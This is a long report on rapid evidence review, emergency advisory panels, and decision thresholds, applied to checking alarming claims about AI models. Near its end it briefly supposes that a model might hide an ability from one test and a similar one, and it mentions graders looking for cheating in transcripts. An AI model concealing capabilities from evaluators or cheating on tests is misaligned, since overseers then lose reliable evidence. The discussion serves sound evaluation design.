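Besides testing a model, a checker can review existing studies. Medical researchers have long done this in a hurry. A systematic review tries to find and assess all the research on a question, and takes 67 weeks on average from registration to publication (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019, *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*). A rapid review drops or shortens some of the steps. *Methods for Developing Evidence Reviews in Short Periods of Time* (Abou-Setta, Jeyaraman and colleagues, 2016) examined the methods of 29 organizations and found that their rapid reviews took about three months on average. The fastest took two weeks, so the research on rapid reviews provides little direct evidence about answers needed in two days.

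### What a rapid review leaves out

Cochrane, an international organization that produces systematic reviews in medicine, also has guidance for rapid reviews. *Updated recommendations for the Cochrane rapid review methods guidance for rapid reviews* (Garritty, Hamel and colleagues, 2024) sets out the current version, which allows up to six months for a review.

| Step | Full review | Cochrane rapid review |
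|---|---|---|
| Question | Broad if necessary, with a written protocol | Narrow, with few treatments and outcomes, but still with a written protocol |
| Search | Many databases, plus unpublished reports | At least two databases, and a limited search for unpublished reports |
| Screening | Two people independently judge every record | Two people judge about 20% of the records, and one person judges the rest if the two agree well |
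| Data extraction | Usually two people | One person extracts the key data, and another checks the critical figures |
| Check for bias in each study | Usually two people | One person makes the judgments, and another verifies them |
| Synthesis | Combined results, with a rating of how certain they are | At least a descriptive summary, with a rating of certainty if time allows |

Most of the 24 recommendations rest on expert opinion. The 20% in the screening step, for example, comes from the experience of Garritty's team.

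The team measures agreement between screeners with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people screen 1,000 records. Each accepts 50, and 40 of those are the same. They agree on 98% of the records, but because both reject nearly everything, they would agree on 90.5% by chance. Kappa is (0.98 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.79, just below the 0.8 that Cochrane suggests as a threshold for letting one person continue alone.

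In a tutorial from the same Cochrane group in *Rapid Reviews*, Garritty, Hamel and Nussbaumer-Streit (2026) say that checking for bias is essential even when time is short. They recommend a full review unless the question is narrow.

### How often do rapid and full reviews agree?

Rapid reviews usually reach conclusions similar to those of full reviews. Abou-Setta and colleagues found nine studies that compared the two. In one, the Scottish Medicines Consortium's rapid reviews agreed with full reviews by NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service, in 20 of 21 cases. In another, a British health insurer's quick appraisals matched NICE's full ones for 90% of 39 procedures. One rapid review found only 3 of the 44 trials in the corresponding full review but still reached the same main conclusion.

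Marshall and colleagues describe a later comparison of 16 pairs, most of which also agreed. In one exception, the full review had missed a key study. In the other, two rapid reviews failed to highlight a link with early death that the full review had found. A checker looking for danger should worry more about missing a finding like that than about the average rate of agreement.

The clearest contradiction was about potato peel as a treatment for burns. *A scoping review of rapid review methods* reports that a rapid review found it effective and a full review found it ineffective, although both searched the literature up to the same date. Only 15% of the trials appeared in both reviews.

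High agreement can be less impressive than it sounds. Two bodies that each approved 80% of treatments at random would still agree 68% of the time. There are also few comparisons, and researchers did not choose the pairs at random. None of the nine studies that Abou-Setta and colleagues found compared how certain the evidence was rated in the two kinds of review. A rapid review could therefore reach the right conclusion with far too much or too little confidence and still be counted as a success.

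### Which search shortcuts cost the most?

Marshall and colleagues tested shortcuts on a much larger scale. For each of 2,512 Cochrane reviews, they removed the studies that a given shortcut would have missed and recalculated the main result. They measured the change in the odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome, such as death, between two groups of patients.

| Shortcut | Result changed by less than 5% | Result changed by 30% or more | No usable data left |
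|---|---|---|---|
| Search only PubMed, a free medical database | 81% | 5% | 4% |
| Ignore studies more than 20 years old | 71% | 7% | 11% |
| Ignore trials with fewer than 50 people | 68% | 7% | 10% |
| Use only the largest trial | 34% | 34% | 2% |
| Ignore trials with fewer than 200 people | 28% | 10% | 45% |
| Ignore studies more than 5 years old | 19% | 15% | 49% |

Searching only PubMed lost less accuracy than the other shortcuts, with about a 10% risk of changing the result by at least 20% or losing it altogether. Marshall and colleagues cite a survey in which policy makers and guideline developers said they would typically tolerate a 10% risk of a wrong answer. PubMed alone therefore looks barely acceptable for an urgent decision, and the simulation probably understates the risk because it assumed that reviewers would find every relevant study in the database. The shortcuts did not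 bias results consistently in one direction, so readers could not correct for them by assuming that the true effect was larger or smaller.

A change in a number may not change anyone's decision. *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches* (2018) repeated the searches for 60 Cochrane reviews in 14 shortened ways and asked the original reviewers whether their conclusions would change. According to Marshall and colleagues, the conclusions would have changed in 8% to 27% of cases, depending on the method. The most reliable shortened search was still fairly thorough, covering three databases and the reference lists of the studies found.

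### One screener or two?

*Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* reports that using one screener saves about 60% of screening time. It also cites a randomized trial by Gartlehner and colleagues in which one person screening abstracts missed 13% of the relevant studies, while two people missed 3%. If the two people's mistakes were independent, they would both miss slightly less than 2% of the relevant studies. The observed 3% is a little higher, perhaps because some abstracts mislead everyone.

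The screener's experience seems to matter a great deal. In *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019) gathered 23 comparisons between one person's choices and a pair's. Single screeners missed a median of 5% of studies, with a range of 0% to 58%. The median was 3% for experienced screeners and 13% for less experienced ones. In seven cases, researchers had also recalculated the review's results without the missed studies. The findings changed substantially in three, all screened by the same less experienced person. Waffenschmidt and colleagues consider a single experienced screener acceptable in a rapid review, while Garritty's team advises against relying on one screener throughout a Cochrane rapid review. Because the evidence covers only nine screeners, and one of them accounted for all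 the substantial changes, the more cautious advice seems better when a second person is available.

Shortcuts can also compound one another. Affengruber, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening*, had three people each carry out a quick review on three topics, and compared the nine results with full Cochrane reviews. Seven reached the same conclusion, but the topics differed sharply:

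- On a drug for Hodgkin's lymphoma, all three people found all three relevant studies. Screening and checking reference lists took a median of about two hours.
- On the timing of a prostate cancer treatment, they found only 40% to 60% of the ten studies. The Cochrane authors would have kept their conclusion but held it with less certainty.
- On giving cash to poor households, they found 38% to 48% of the 21 studies. In two of the three cases, the Cochrane authors could no longer draw a conclusion.

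In the last two topics, the lone screeners missed a median of 31% of the relevant studies the search had found, far more than the 5% in Waffenschmidt's data. On cash transfers, the search also failed, because most of the relevant work was in journals that PubMed doesn't cover or not in journals at all.

A large enough team can save time without dropping the second screener. In *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, online volunteers finished three of four screening tasks within 48 hours and the fourth soon afterward. They wrongly rejected 4 of 109 relevant studies.

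### How much did COVID-19 preprints change?

A preprint is a paper posted before other scientists have reviewed it for a journal. During the pandemic, governments had to decide whether to act on preprints or wait. Researchers later compared many of these preprints with their published versions.

*Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* followed 152 trial preprints from 2021, of which 119 later appeared in journals. The published version differed from the preprint in its outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions in 55% of those 119 trials, but the main conclusion changed in only two (2%). *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* covered the early pandemic and found important changes more often. Among 139 studies with more than one version, the conclusion in the abstract changed in 24%, and the results changed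 importantly in 21%.

The 24% counts any change to the abstract's conclusion, across several kinds of study and including changes from one preprint to the next, while the 2% counts only changes to the main conclusions of randomized trials. Some of the early changes also reflected new data, since a third of the changes in results came with a change in the number of patients. So a randomized trial's main finding will probably stay the same through peer review, but an early study of another kind deserves more caution.

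Neither comparison shows that the findings were true. About a fifth of the 2021 trial preprints had no journal version to compare, and these may have been the weaker ones. If reviewers never see the underlying data, the preprint and the published paper can contain the same false numbers.

### The Surgisphere papers

On May 22, 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were trying against COVID-19. It reported that the drug did not help hospital patients and raised their risk of death. Surgisphere, a small American company, supplied the data, which supposedly covered 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals. Its founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's four authors.

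The next day, the World Health Organization (WHO) decided to stop enrolling patients in the hydroxychloroquine arm of Solidarity, its international trial of COVID-19 treatments. It announced the decision on May 25, as Health Policy Watch's *WHO Pauses Hydroxychloroquine Arm Of COVID-19 Clinical Trial* reported. Regulators in Britain, France and elsewhere paused other trials.

Outside scientists soon found the numbers implausible. The database had assigned an Asian hospital to Australia, and few people in the field had heard of it, despite its size. On May 28, more than 180 scientists signed a letter asking for the full dataset, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Major Study That Raised Concerns About Hydroxychloroquine Has Been Retracted*. Desai and his three co-authors at first corrected some of the data. Health Policy Watch's *The Lancet Retracts Hydroxychloroquine Paper* explains that the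 co-authors then arranged an independent review, which was meant to establish where the data came from, confirm that the database was complete and repeat the analysis. Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset or its contracts with hospitals, citing confidentiality.

By June 3, *The Lancet* had warned readers about the paper, and the WHO had resumed its trial after a safety committee found no reason in the trial's own mortality data to change it. On June 4, 13 days after publication, the three co-authors retracted the paper because they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources." *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper based on Surgisphere data the same day.

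Hydroxychloroquine did turn out to be ineffective. On June 5, investigators running RECOVERY, a British trial, announced that it did not reduce deaths among hospital patients, and on June 17 the WHO dropped the drug from its Solidarity trial. But these results didn't vindicate the *Lancet* paper, whose alarming claim was that the drug killed people.

More thorough reviewing could have raised doubts about the paper but not resolved them. A second screener would also have included it, and searching another database would have found another copy. Careful readers spotted warning signs within a week, but they could not tell from reading alone whether the patients existed. Surgisphere's failure to supply the data when asked was enough to show that nobody should rely on the paper. If *The Lancet* or the WHO had required access to the data before acting on the paper, the problem could have surfaced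 before the trials stopped.

A checker could have done this without compromising patient privacy. Stephen Evans, a medical statistician, told New Atlas that hospitals could at least have confirmed that they had supplied data and roughly how many patients it covered. A checker could have telephoned ten of the 671 hospitals, chosen at random. If half the hospitals had never taken part, the chance that all ten would truthfully confirm their participation is about one in a thousand. A spreadsheet alone would have been weaker evidence, since someone can invent a plausible one.

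### Applying this to AI claims

All these comparisons come from medicine, so applying them to AI takes some judgment. The biggest difference is that a checker with access to an AI model can often rerun the test behind a claim, while a drug reviewer can't repeat a clinical trial over a weekend. When a rerun is possible, an hour spent arranging access is probably more useful than an hour looking for one more relevant paper.

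The raw data behind an AI claim are the full transcripts of the runs, including the failures, and the exact prompts, scoring rules and model version. A checker should ask for them on the first day and say publicly if the claimant refuses. Some transcripts are too dangerous to publish, but a claimant who won't show them even to a trusted examiner in confidence gives outsiders little reason to believe the claim. If the claim is about misuse, a checker can ask the supposed victims, or other companies that should have matching records, to confirm it.

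Reading existing studies still matters for claims about a model's effect on people, such as whether it helps novices with laboratory biology, because a new trial takes months. There may be only a handful of these studies. Garritty's team suggests having two people screen every record, if feasible, when there are fewer than a few hundred. So for most AI claims, using a single screener would save perhaps a few hours but risk missing one of the few relevant studies.

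Restricting the search to academic databases lost the least accuracy of the shortcuts in Marshall's simulation, but it could be among the most damaging for AI, because much of the evidence is in developers' system cards, evaluators' websites and government reports. The cash-transfer reviews show what can happen when a search misses that kind of material. Reviewers would do better to search fewer academic databases and go directly to the organizations that test models.

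A date limit probably reduces accuracy less in AI reviews than in medical ones. A drug stays the same for decades, so old trials remain relevant, but a result from 2024 is weak evidence about the limits of a model released in late 2026. The checker should still keep older studies that supply a human baseline or show how a test works.

Relying on only the largest study would be risky. In medicine, doing so changed the result by at least 30% in a third of cases. The largest trial so far of AI help in the laboratory had 153 participants, but a smaller study of a newer model might be more relevant to a decision now.

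Checkers can also apply the 20% rule to grading transcripts. Two people would independently grade a fifth of the runs, looking for cheating as well as success, and one would continue alone only if their grades agreed well. If there are only ten runs, both people should read all of them.

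## How well have emergency advisory committees performed?

Governments and international bodies in a crisis often can't wait even for a rapid review, so they convene a group of experts at short notice and ask for their judgment. Such a group is called an emergency advisory committee. The five cases below went well or badly for quite different reasons. The UN mission to Ghouta, in Syria, was a fact-finding team rather than a committee, but its task was the most similar to checking a disputed claim.

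| Case | Question | From alarm to advice | Evidence at the time | Advice or finding | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vaccine advisers on swine flu, 1976 | Should the country prepare for a pandemic? | About four weeks | An outbreak at one army base, with one death | Prepare to vaccinate the public | No pandemic came, and doctors linked the vaccine to a serious illness |
| UK science advisers on Fukushima, 2011 | Should British people leave Tokyo? | Two to four days | Very little about the state of the reactors | Even a severe accident would not require evacuating Tokyo | Right about Tokyo, but the first worst case was too mild |
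| UN mission to Ghouta, 2013 | Did someone use chemical weapons? | 23 days | Rocket remains, and samples from the ground and from survivors | Yes, on a relatively large scale | The finding has held up |
| WHO Emergency Committee, January 2020 | Is the outbreak an international emergency? | About three weeks to "not yet," then a week to "yes" | 557 confirmed cases, then 7,711 in China alone | Divided at first, then in favor of declaring an emergency | Probably at least a week late |
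| UK science advisers on COVID-19, early 2020 | How bad could it get, and what would slow it? | First meeting after about three weeks; household isolation "soon" after another seven | Case data that were five to seven days old | Gradual measures until mid-March | Good science in many respects, but too slow to see how far the virus had spread |

### Swine flu in 1976

Early in 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a type of flu virus that normally infects pigs. One left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. Harvey Fineberg, a physician who later studied the government's response, told WNYC Studios that the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) had found the type of virus that caused the pandemic of 1918–19.

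The CDC's vaccine advisers met on March 10 and favored preparing to vaccinate the public. Two weeks later, President Gerald Ford announced a program to vaccinate virtually the whole population. No outbreak followed anywhere else, but vaccination still began in October. It stopped in December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine and doctors had linked it to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and sometimes death.

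Officials had to decide in March whether to order vaccine, because manufacturers needed months to make it. If they had waited until autumn, they might have had none when it was needed. But ordering vaccine in March did not commit them to using it in October. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Neustadt and Fineberg criticized the government for deciding more than it had to and for not preparing to reconsider.

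Some people had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until the virus reappeared. The main objection was that flu might spread faster than health departments could get the vaccine to people. That worry was reasonable in March but weaker by October, after months without an outbreak. *Reflections*, a later chapter of the book, discusses a recommendation from Congress's auditors that officials who have to act on very limited data should set points at which they will formally re-evaluate the program.

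Ford invited the scientists at a White House meeting to raise doubts, and none did. Their silence was weak evidence that they agreed, because people are often reluctant to object in front of their colleagues and a president. Nobody gave Ford a probability, so he couldn't tell whether a "possible" pandemic meant one chance in two or one in fifty.

Ordering the vaccine may have been reasonable even though no pandemic came. If the chance of a pandemic was one in ten, the precaution would turn out to be unnecessary nine times out of ten and might still be worth paying for. Going ahead in October with a plan based on what people had feared in March was more clearly a mistake.

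### Fukushima in 2011

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has no permanent members. The government's chief scientific adviser picks experts to suit the crisis, chairs their meetings and takes their conclusions to COBR, the government's emergency committee.

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power that kept the reactors cool at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. John Beddington, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, had to advise whether British people should leave Japan and whether the embassy in Tokyo should close. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) first met on March 13, according to *JB's advice about Fukushima*, a mailing-list post that reproduces some of its minutes. Beddington later said in BCCJ Acumen's *BCCJ Event June 2011* (2011) that the question was fairly straightforward but that the advisers had "almost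 no information."

The advisers dealt with this by calculating a "reasonable worst case," which required them to estimate how bad the accident could plausibly get but not to know what was happening inside the reactors. The calculation starts with a severe but believable accident and estimates how much radioactive material would escape. It then models where the wind would carry the material and compares the likely dose at each distance with the level at which people should leave.

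*Japan Nuclear Update* (2011) contains Atkinson's notes on a conference call that Beddington held with the embassy on March 15. The worst case at that point, a total meltdown of one reactor followed by an explosion, would have required an exclusion zone of at most 50 km. Tokyo is more than 200 km from the plant.

That estimate soon looked too optimistic. *British ministers 'spooked' by chief scientific advisor* (Wright, 2011) reported that within 24 hours of a Cabinet briefing, the situation was worse than Beddington's most pessimistic forecast, and that this had delayed the advice to leave Tokyo. On March 17 the government told British people to "consider leaving" the city. In Tozen Union's *18 March, 1600hrs, British Embassy Briefing*, Beddington explained that the advisers had at first worried mainly about reactor meltdowns but had since become concerned about the spent fuel pools as well.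 *UK was set for 'worst case scenario' at Fukushima* (domain-b, 2011) reported that a later worst case involved a larger release of radiation than at Chernobyl, and that the embassy made plans to hand out iodine pills.

Nobody had to evacuate Tokyo, so SAGE's main judgment held up. But a worst case covers only the failures that people think to include. *Fukushima Crisis Concealed* (2025) describes a secret Japanese government scenario that did include evacuating the capital. SAGE could correct its first estimate quickly because it kept meeting, five times in the first six days and ten times by mid-April.

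### Ghouta in 2013

On August 21, 2013, rockets hit Ghouta, in the Damascus suburbs, and many people died with signs of nerve-gas poisoning. A UN team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström was already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations. The Trench's *UN Report on CW attacks now published* lists one from Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, as part of the original mission. The team had its experts, equipment and procedures in place before the Ghouta attack, which it went on to investigate.

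The United Nations mission led by Åke Sellström submitted its *Report on the Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons in the Ghouta Area* on September 13, 2013. According to India TV's *Chemical weapons were used in Syria's Ghouta area*, Sellström wrote that the samples provided "clear and convincing evidence" of rockets containing the nerve agent sarin.

The finding was convincing partly because it rested on several kinds of evidence. EA WorldView's *The Conclusions of the Final Report of the UN Mission* quotes this evidence, which included sarin in the exploded rockets and contaminated ground near where they had landed. The team also interviewed survivors and took medical samples from them. Somebody might have planted a contaminated rocket, but faking matching traces in the bodies of dozens of people would have been much harder.

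The team's mandate was to determine whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. This limited the team to a question it could answer with samples. But governments most wanted to know who was responsible, and they went on arguing about it. The report helped a little with that question, because it recorded the types of rocket and the directions some had apparently come from.

### The WHO's Emergency Committee in January 2020

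The WHO's Emergency Committee advises on whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern," the organization's formal alarm. According to WHO (2020), the Director-General convenes the members, who declare any conflicts of interest, hear from the affected countries and give their advice. The Director-General then decides.

The World Health Organization's emergency committee met about the new coronavirus on January 22 and 23, 2020. By the second day, China had reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths, and the members knew the virus was spreading between people. Didier Houssin, the chair, said half of them wanted to declare an emergency, according to Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020). Several others thought it was too early, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of the declaration. Tedros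 Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, did not declare an emergency.

Although no global emergency was declared, the committee told all countries to prepare to find cases, isolate them and trace their contacts. The Star's headline, *WHO says 'too early' to declare outbreak in China a global emergency* (2020), left out this warning. The committee's members recognized the problem and asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

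The committee's members offered to meet again in about ten days and did so after seven. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations Emergency Committee* (2020) records 7,711 confirmed cases in China and 83 in 18 other countries, with spread between people in three of those countries. The committee agreed that the outbreak now met the criteria for an emergency, and Tedros declared one that day.

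China's confirmed cases had risen about 14-fold in a week. SAGE estimated at the time that cases doubled every three or four days, which would produce only a three- to fivefold rise. Much of the rest probably came from doctors confirming a backlog of earlier infections. If so, the members who thought on January 23 that it was too early to declare an emergency had been looking at figures well behind the real outbreak.

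The lost week may have mattered less than the month that followed. The British governments knew the worst case by February 2020, yet Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, called it "a lost month" when she published her findings (*Module 2 Report*). In 2024, countries added a "pandemic emergency" level to the WHO's rules, but it is above the existing alarm, so a committee that is half convinced still has no formal way to say so.

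### SAGE in early 2020

SAGE first met about the coronavirus on January 22, 2020, the same day as the WHO's committee. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, chaired it with Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. By February 2022 it had met 105 times, and more than 350 scientists had contributed.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* praises SAGE for high-quality advice "at extreme pace" but calls the governments' response "too little, too late." The inquiry concluded that the March 23 lockdown should have begun a week earlier. It cites modeling that suggests an earlier start would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 1.

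Late data explain part of the delay. The *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), from March 13, record that the modelers' data were five to seven days old. If infections were doubling every three or four days, as the *SAGE 2 minutes* (2020) had estimated in January, there were 2.4 to 5 times as many infections as the modelers could see. The UK also had too few tests to find many of its cases. Pym, in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, reports that the inquiry found that containment had failed by March 12 but that the experts did not advise a change because they didn't know how widely the virus was spreading.

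How SAGE understood its task was also a problem. On March 13 it learned there were more cases than it had thought, but it still saw "no strong scientific grounds to hasten or delay" household isolation or the distancing of vulnerable people to manage the epidemic's curve. It did recommend introducing household isolation as soon as practically possible. The advisers were trying to keep the epidemic within what hospitals could handle. They agreed unanimously that suppressing the virus completely would lead to a second peak, but this did not settle whether the country should try to avoid the first one. Vallance later said the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave, according to the BBC.

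Ministers had not made their aims clear. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), Hallett describes requests for advice that were too broad, too narrow or vague. The epidemiologist John Edmunds told the inquiry that SAGE's modeling group was slow to examine lockdowns in detail, partly because he wasn't sure such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers were therefore waiting for advice that depended partly on the modelers' guesses about what ministers would rule out.

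Vallance and Whitty drew up the first list of experts with SAGE's staff, and Vallance acknowledged a tendency to choose people who were already "known." Leon Danon, another modeler, thought the modeling group relied too heavily on two London institutions and that its advice was less robust as a result. Whitty made the fair point, in reply to calls for much wider membership, that members of a very large group have less chance to challenge one another. Hallett recommended a standing register of experts that anyone suitable can apply to join. The government says in the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) that it already has a register and will improve it, but can't rely on one for every unexpected crisis.

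### Did consensus hide disagreement?

SAGE gave its written advice as minutes that presented a single view. This was a reform recommended after the 2009 flu pandemic, when an official review called for giving ministers "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice." Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modeling group, estimated that reaching consensus added at most two days.

The minutes left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modeling group, argued that a single view gives policy makers too few options and pushes them toward one course of action. Whitty and Vallance tried to describe the range of opinion when they briefed the prime minister, but that helped only people who heard the briefing or read notes of it.

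Jonathan Van-Tam, Whitty's deputy, defended the practice of giving consensus advice. He said that if advisers gave the prime minister several competing opinions, the prime minister would ask which one to believe and end up following one person's view. A closing statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) also argued that consensus had not suppressed dissent and that nobody had offered a convincing alternative.

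Hallett thought that consensus had worked on balance, and that recording every variation of opinion would have taken too long. But she wanted future minutes to give the group's level of confidence and explain the main uncertainties, which SAGE's minutes had done only occasionally. This seems right, because a minister who follows the central view can still benefit from knowing that a quarter of the group rejects it.

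Outsiders had even less information, because SAGE did not publish its minutes until May 29, 2020. Other scientists therefore couldn't check them for mistakes during the weeks when a correction would have been most useful. Ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of 30 press conferences between March 17 and April 17. Whitty and Vallance later criticized the phrase. It made a political choice sound like a scientific result, and Hallett suggests it may have contributed to the abuse scientists received.

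### Is faster advice worse?

The cases don't show that panels give better advice when they take longer. SAGE took only days over Fukushima and got its main question right, while the American officials had weeks in 1976, and the government then had months in which it could have changed the plan. The cases don't show that slower advice is worse either, because the questions differed so much in difficulty.

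Comparing cases handled by the same body is more informative. By December 2013, when the UN's Syria team published its final report, governments had reported 16 alleged chemical attacks, and the team had investigated seven. One was at Khan al-Asal in March, five months before the team reached Syria. The team reported credible information that chemical weapons had been used there, but it could not verify this independently because it lacked samples whose handling it could trace (United Nations, 2013). It had much longer to consider Khan al-Asal than Ghouta but reached a weaker conclusion, because it had arrived too late to collect the evidence.

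SAGE worked in broadly the same way in 2011 and 2020. For Fukushima, the answer to its question had a physical limit, since a reactor contains a known amount of fuel. For COVID-19, the answer depended on how millions of people would behave and what ministers were willing to do. SAGE had far more time in 2020 but did worse on its central question, probably because that question was harder.

The evidence improved in the week between the WHO committee's two meetings, and the members came to agree. Waiting has some value when new data are on the way. But *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic* (Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues, 2009) points out that acting early means deciding while the threat is still modest. A committee that waits for certainty may miss the best time to act.

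To separate the effect of speed from that of poor data, we can ask what more discussion would have achieved without new information. In January 2020 it would probably have achieved very little, because the WHO committee's members mainly disagreed about how to apply a yes-or-no rule to facts they all had. In March 2020, another week of discussion would have made things worse, while fresher data and a clearer aim would have helped. Fukushima is the one case where haste may have caused an error. The advisers could have known on March 13 that the plant stored spent fuel, and with another day to think they might have included it in the first worst-case scenario.

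These five cases don't give an error rate for emergency panels. If two of five randomly chosen panels had failed, the true failure rate could still be anywhere from about 5% to 85% (at 95% confidence). These five are not a random sample, either. They are famous, and people have studied them partly because something went wrong or the stakes were high. A panel that gave good advice about a minor scare probably didn't lead to a public inquiry. Replacing two of the five with, say, the WHO's 2009 influenza committee and the experts who met before the L'Aquila earthquake would change the tally without changing how reliable such panels are.

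### Designing a panel for an AI claim

A panel asked to judge an alarming AI claim should first negotiate which question it will answer. Testers can answer "Can this version, without safeguards, take over an undefended office network on a stated budget?" from recorded runs. The answer to "Is this model safe to release?" depends on what attackers, customers and governments do, so that question is closer to SAGE's task in 2020 than to the UN team's in Ghouta. The government will still want an answer to the wider question, but the panel can tell it which parts the evidence covers.

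A worst-case estimate may also help, but it would need more caution than at Fukushima. An AI model has no equivalent of a reactor's fixed amount of fuel, so the panel would have to judge how many people might misuse the model and how well defenders would respond. It should list the possibilities it left out and label the result as a scenario. In autumn 2020, British ministers publicly cited draft worst cases to justify a second lockdown, and the press attacked the modelers when those "predictions" did not come true.

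The panel also needs more than two possible answers. A finding of "likely, but not confirmed" would let a government warn hospitals and banks without announcing that the claim is true. The WHO's experience suggests putting the practical advice first, because many people will stop reading a report that opens with "no emergency."

Evidence about AI models can also arrive late, as SAGE's data did. The tests in AISI's first published evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview were good, but they covered a version that was already out of date. A panel should therefore give the date and model version of its evidence as well as the date of its report.

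For recording dissent, members could each write down a probability and their main reason before the discussion begins. This takes a few minutes, and it avoids relying on people to speak up in a room where everyone else seems to agree. The report can then give the number on each side, as the NSABB did with its vote of 12 to 6 on one of the bird flu papers. A finding might look like this:

> As of June 4, five of the seven members think it likely that version 3 of the model, without safeguards, can take over a small undefended network without human help. Two think the successful runs may reflect a flaw in the test. Nobody has yet tried the model against active defenders. The panel will meet again on June 11, or sooner if the developer changes the model.

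The panel's first report should set the date of its next meeting, before anyone has a reputation to protect by standing firm. A government can help by splitting its decision into stages, which American officials failed to do in 1976. It might ask a developer to delay a release for a week and tell software companies to prepare fixes, but decide on a longer ban only after the panel meets again. A week's delay also has drawbacks, especially if defenders would have used the model to find flaws, so it should end unless the government renews it.

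The decision whether to restrict the model depends not only on the example finding but also on the model's benefits, the law and how much risk the public will accept. A minister or another accountable official should make that decision and explain it under their own name. Officials should tell the panel at the start which options they are weighing, so that it can describe the likely effect of each without choosing between them. SAGE's modelers lost time because they didn't know which measures ministers would consider.

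## When is an incomplete answer enough to act on?

A panel's finding of "likely, but not confirmed" gives a minister an idea of the danger, but the minister still has to decide whether it is enough to restrict a model. A simple rule from decision theory compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. Call the cost C, the loss L and the probability that the danger is real p. Doing nothing costs p × L on average, so the precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

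p > C / L

Suppose a government can restrict a model for a year at a cost of $1 billion, and a real danger would do $20 billion of damage in that time. The ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is 5%, so a government that gives the claim a 10% chance of being true should act, even though it thinks the claim is probably false.

The rule assumes the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the threshold doubles to 10%. In general, a precaution that prevents a share e of the loss is worth taking when p is above C/(e × L). Restricting one model may prevent very little if attackers can switch to another that is nearly as good.

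The rule also assumes that officials can measure the cost and the loss in the same units, care only about the average outcome, and have to decide now. A government that especially fears the worst case would act at a lower probability. One that can wait without much harm may want more evidence first.

### What a quick test can change

Take a claim that has a 10% chance of being true before anyone tests it. A quick test detects a real danger 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 20% of the time. For 1,000 such claims, the average results would be:

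| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger is real | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Danger is not real | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the danger is real | 80/260, or about 31% | 20/740, or about 2.7% | 10% |

Even after a positive result, the claim is more likely to be false than true. Before testing, false claims outnumber true ones nine to one, so they produce most of the positive results.

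The government with the 5% threshold would act on a positive result and stand down after a negative one. With different stakes, it might do the same thing whatever the result. If the loss is more than about 37 times the cost (740/20), the 2.7% probability that remains after a negative result is still above the threshold, so the government should not stand down. If the loss is less than 3.25 times the cost (260/80), even a positive result doesn't justify the precaution. The team can work out these limits before it starts checking. If the stakes fall outside them, it needs a better test or a different precaution.

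The starting probability matters a great deal. If it were 1%, a positive result would raise it only to about 4%. If it were 30%, a negative result would still leave it at about 10%. Testers of AI models also seldom know their tests' error rates, because they can't count the dangers they missed until those dangers come to light. A second, independent negative result would reduce the 2.7% to about 0.7%, but repeating the test may help less than that, because a model that hid an ability from one test might well hide it from a similar one.

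### Is it worth waiting?

By the government's figures, acting at once costs $1 billion. If the government tests first and acts only on a positive result, it pays the $1 billion in 26% of cases and suffers the $20 billion loss in the 2% of cases where the test misses a real danger. Testing first therefore costs an average of $660 million, so the test is worth up to $340 million.

That calculation assumes no damage occurs during the wait. If a real danger would do more than about a fifth of its damage before the result arrived, acting at once would be better.

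The government could also restrict the model only while the test runs, and lift the restriction if the result is negative. Suppose this costs $50 million and prevents all damage during the test. The average total is then $710 million, however fast the danger develops. This is better than acting at once. It is also better than waiting without a restriction if a real danger would do more than about 3% of its damage during the test.

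The case for a temporary measure depends on being able to undo it. A government can end a delay next week, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Officials therefore have more reason to delay an open-weight release until a better test is done than to delay the release of a model that the developer can switch off.

Waiting for a better answer is worthwhile only if the answer arrives in time to be useful. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its safety policy, it noted that more powerful models are available by the time laboratory studies of biological risk finish. A government that waited for such a study might therefore get a good answer about a model that attackers had stopped using.

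### Putting a figure on the loss

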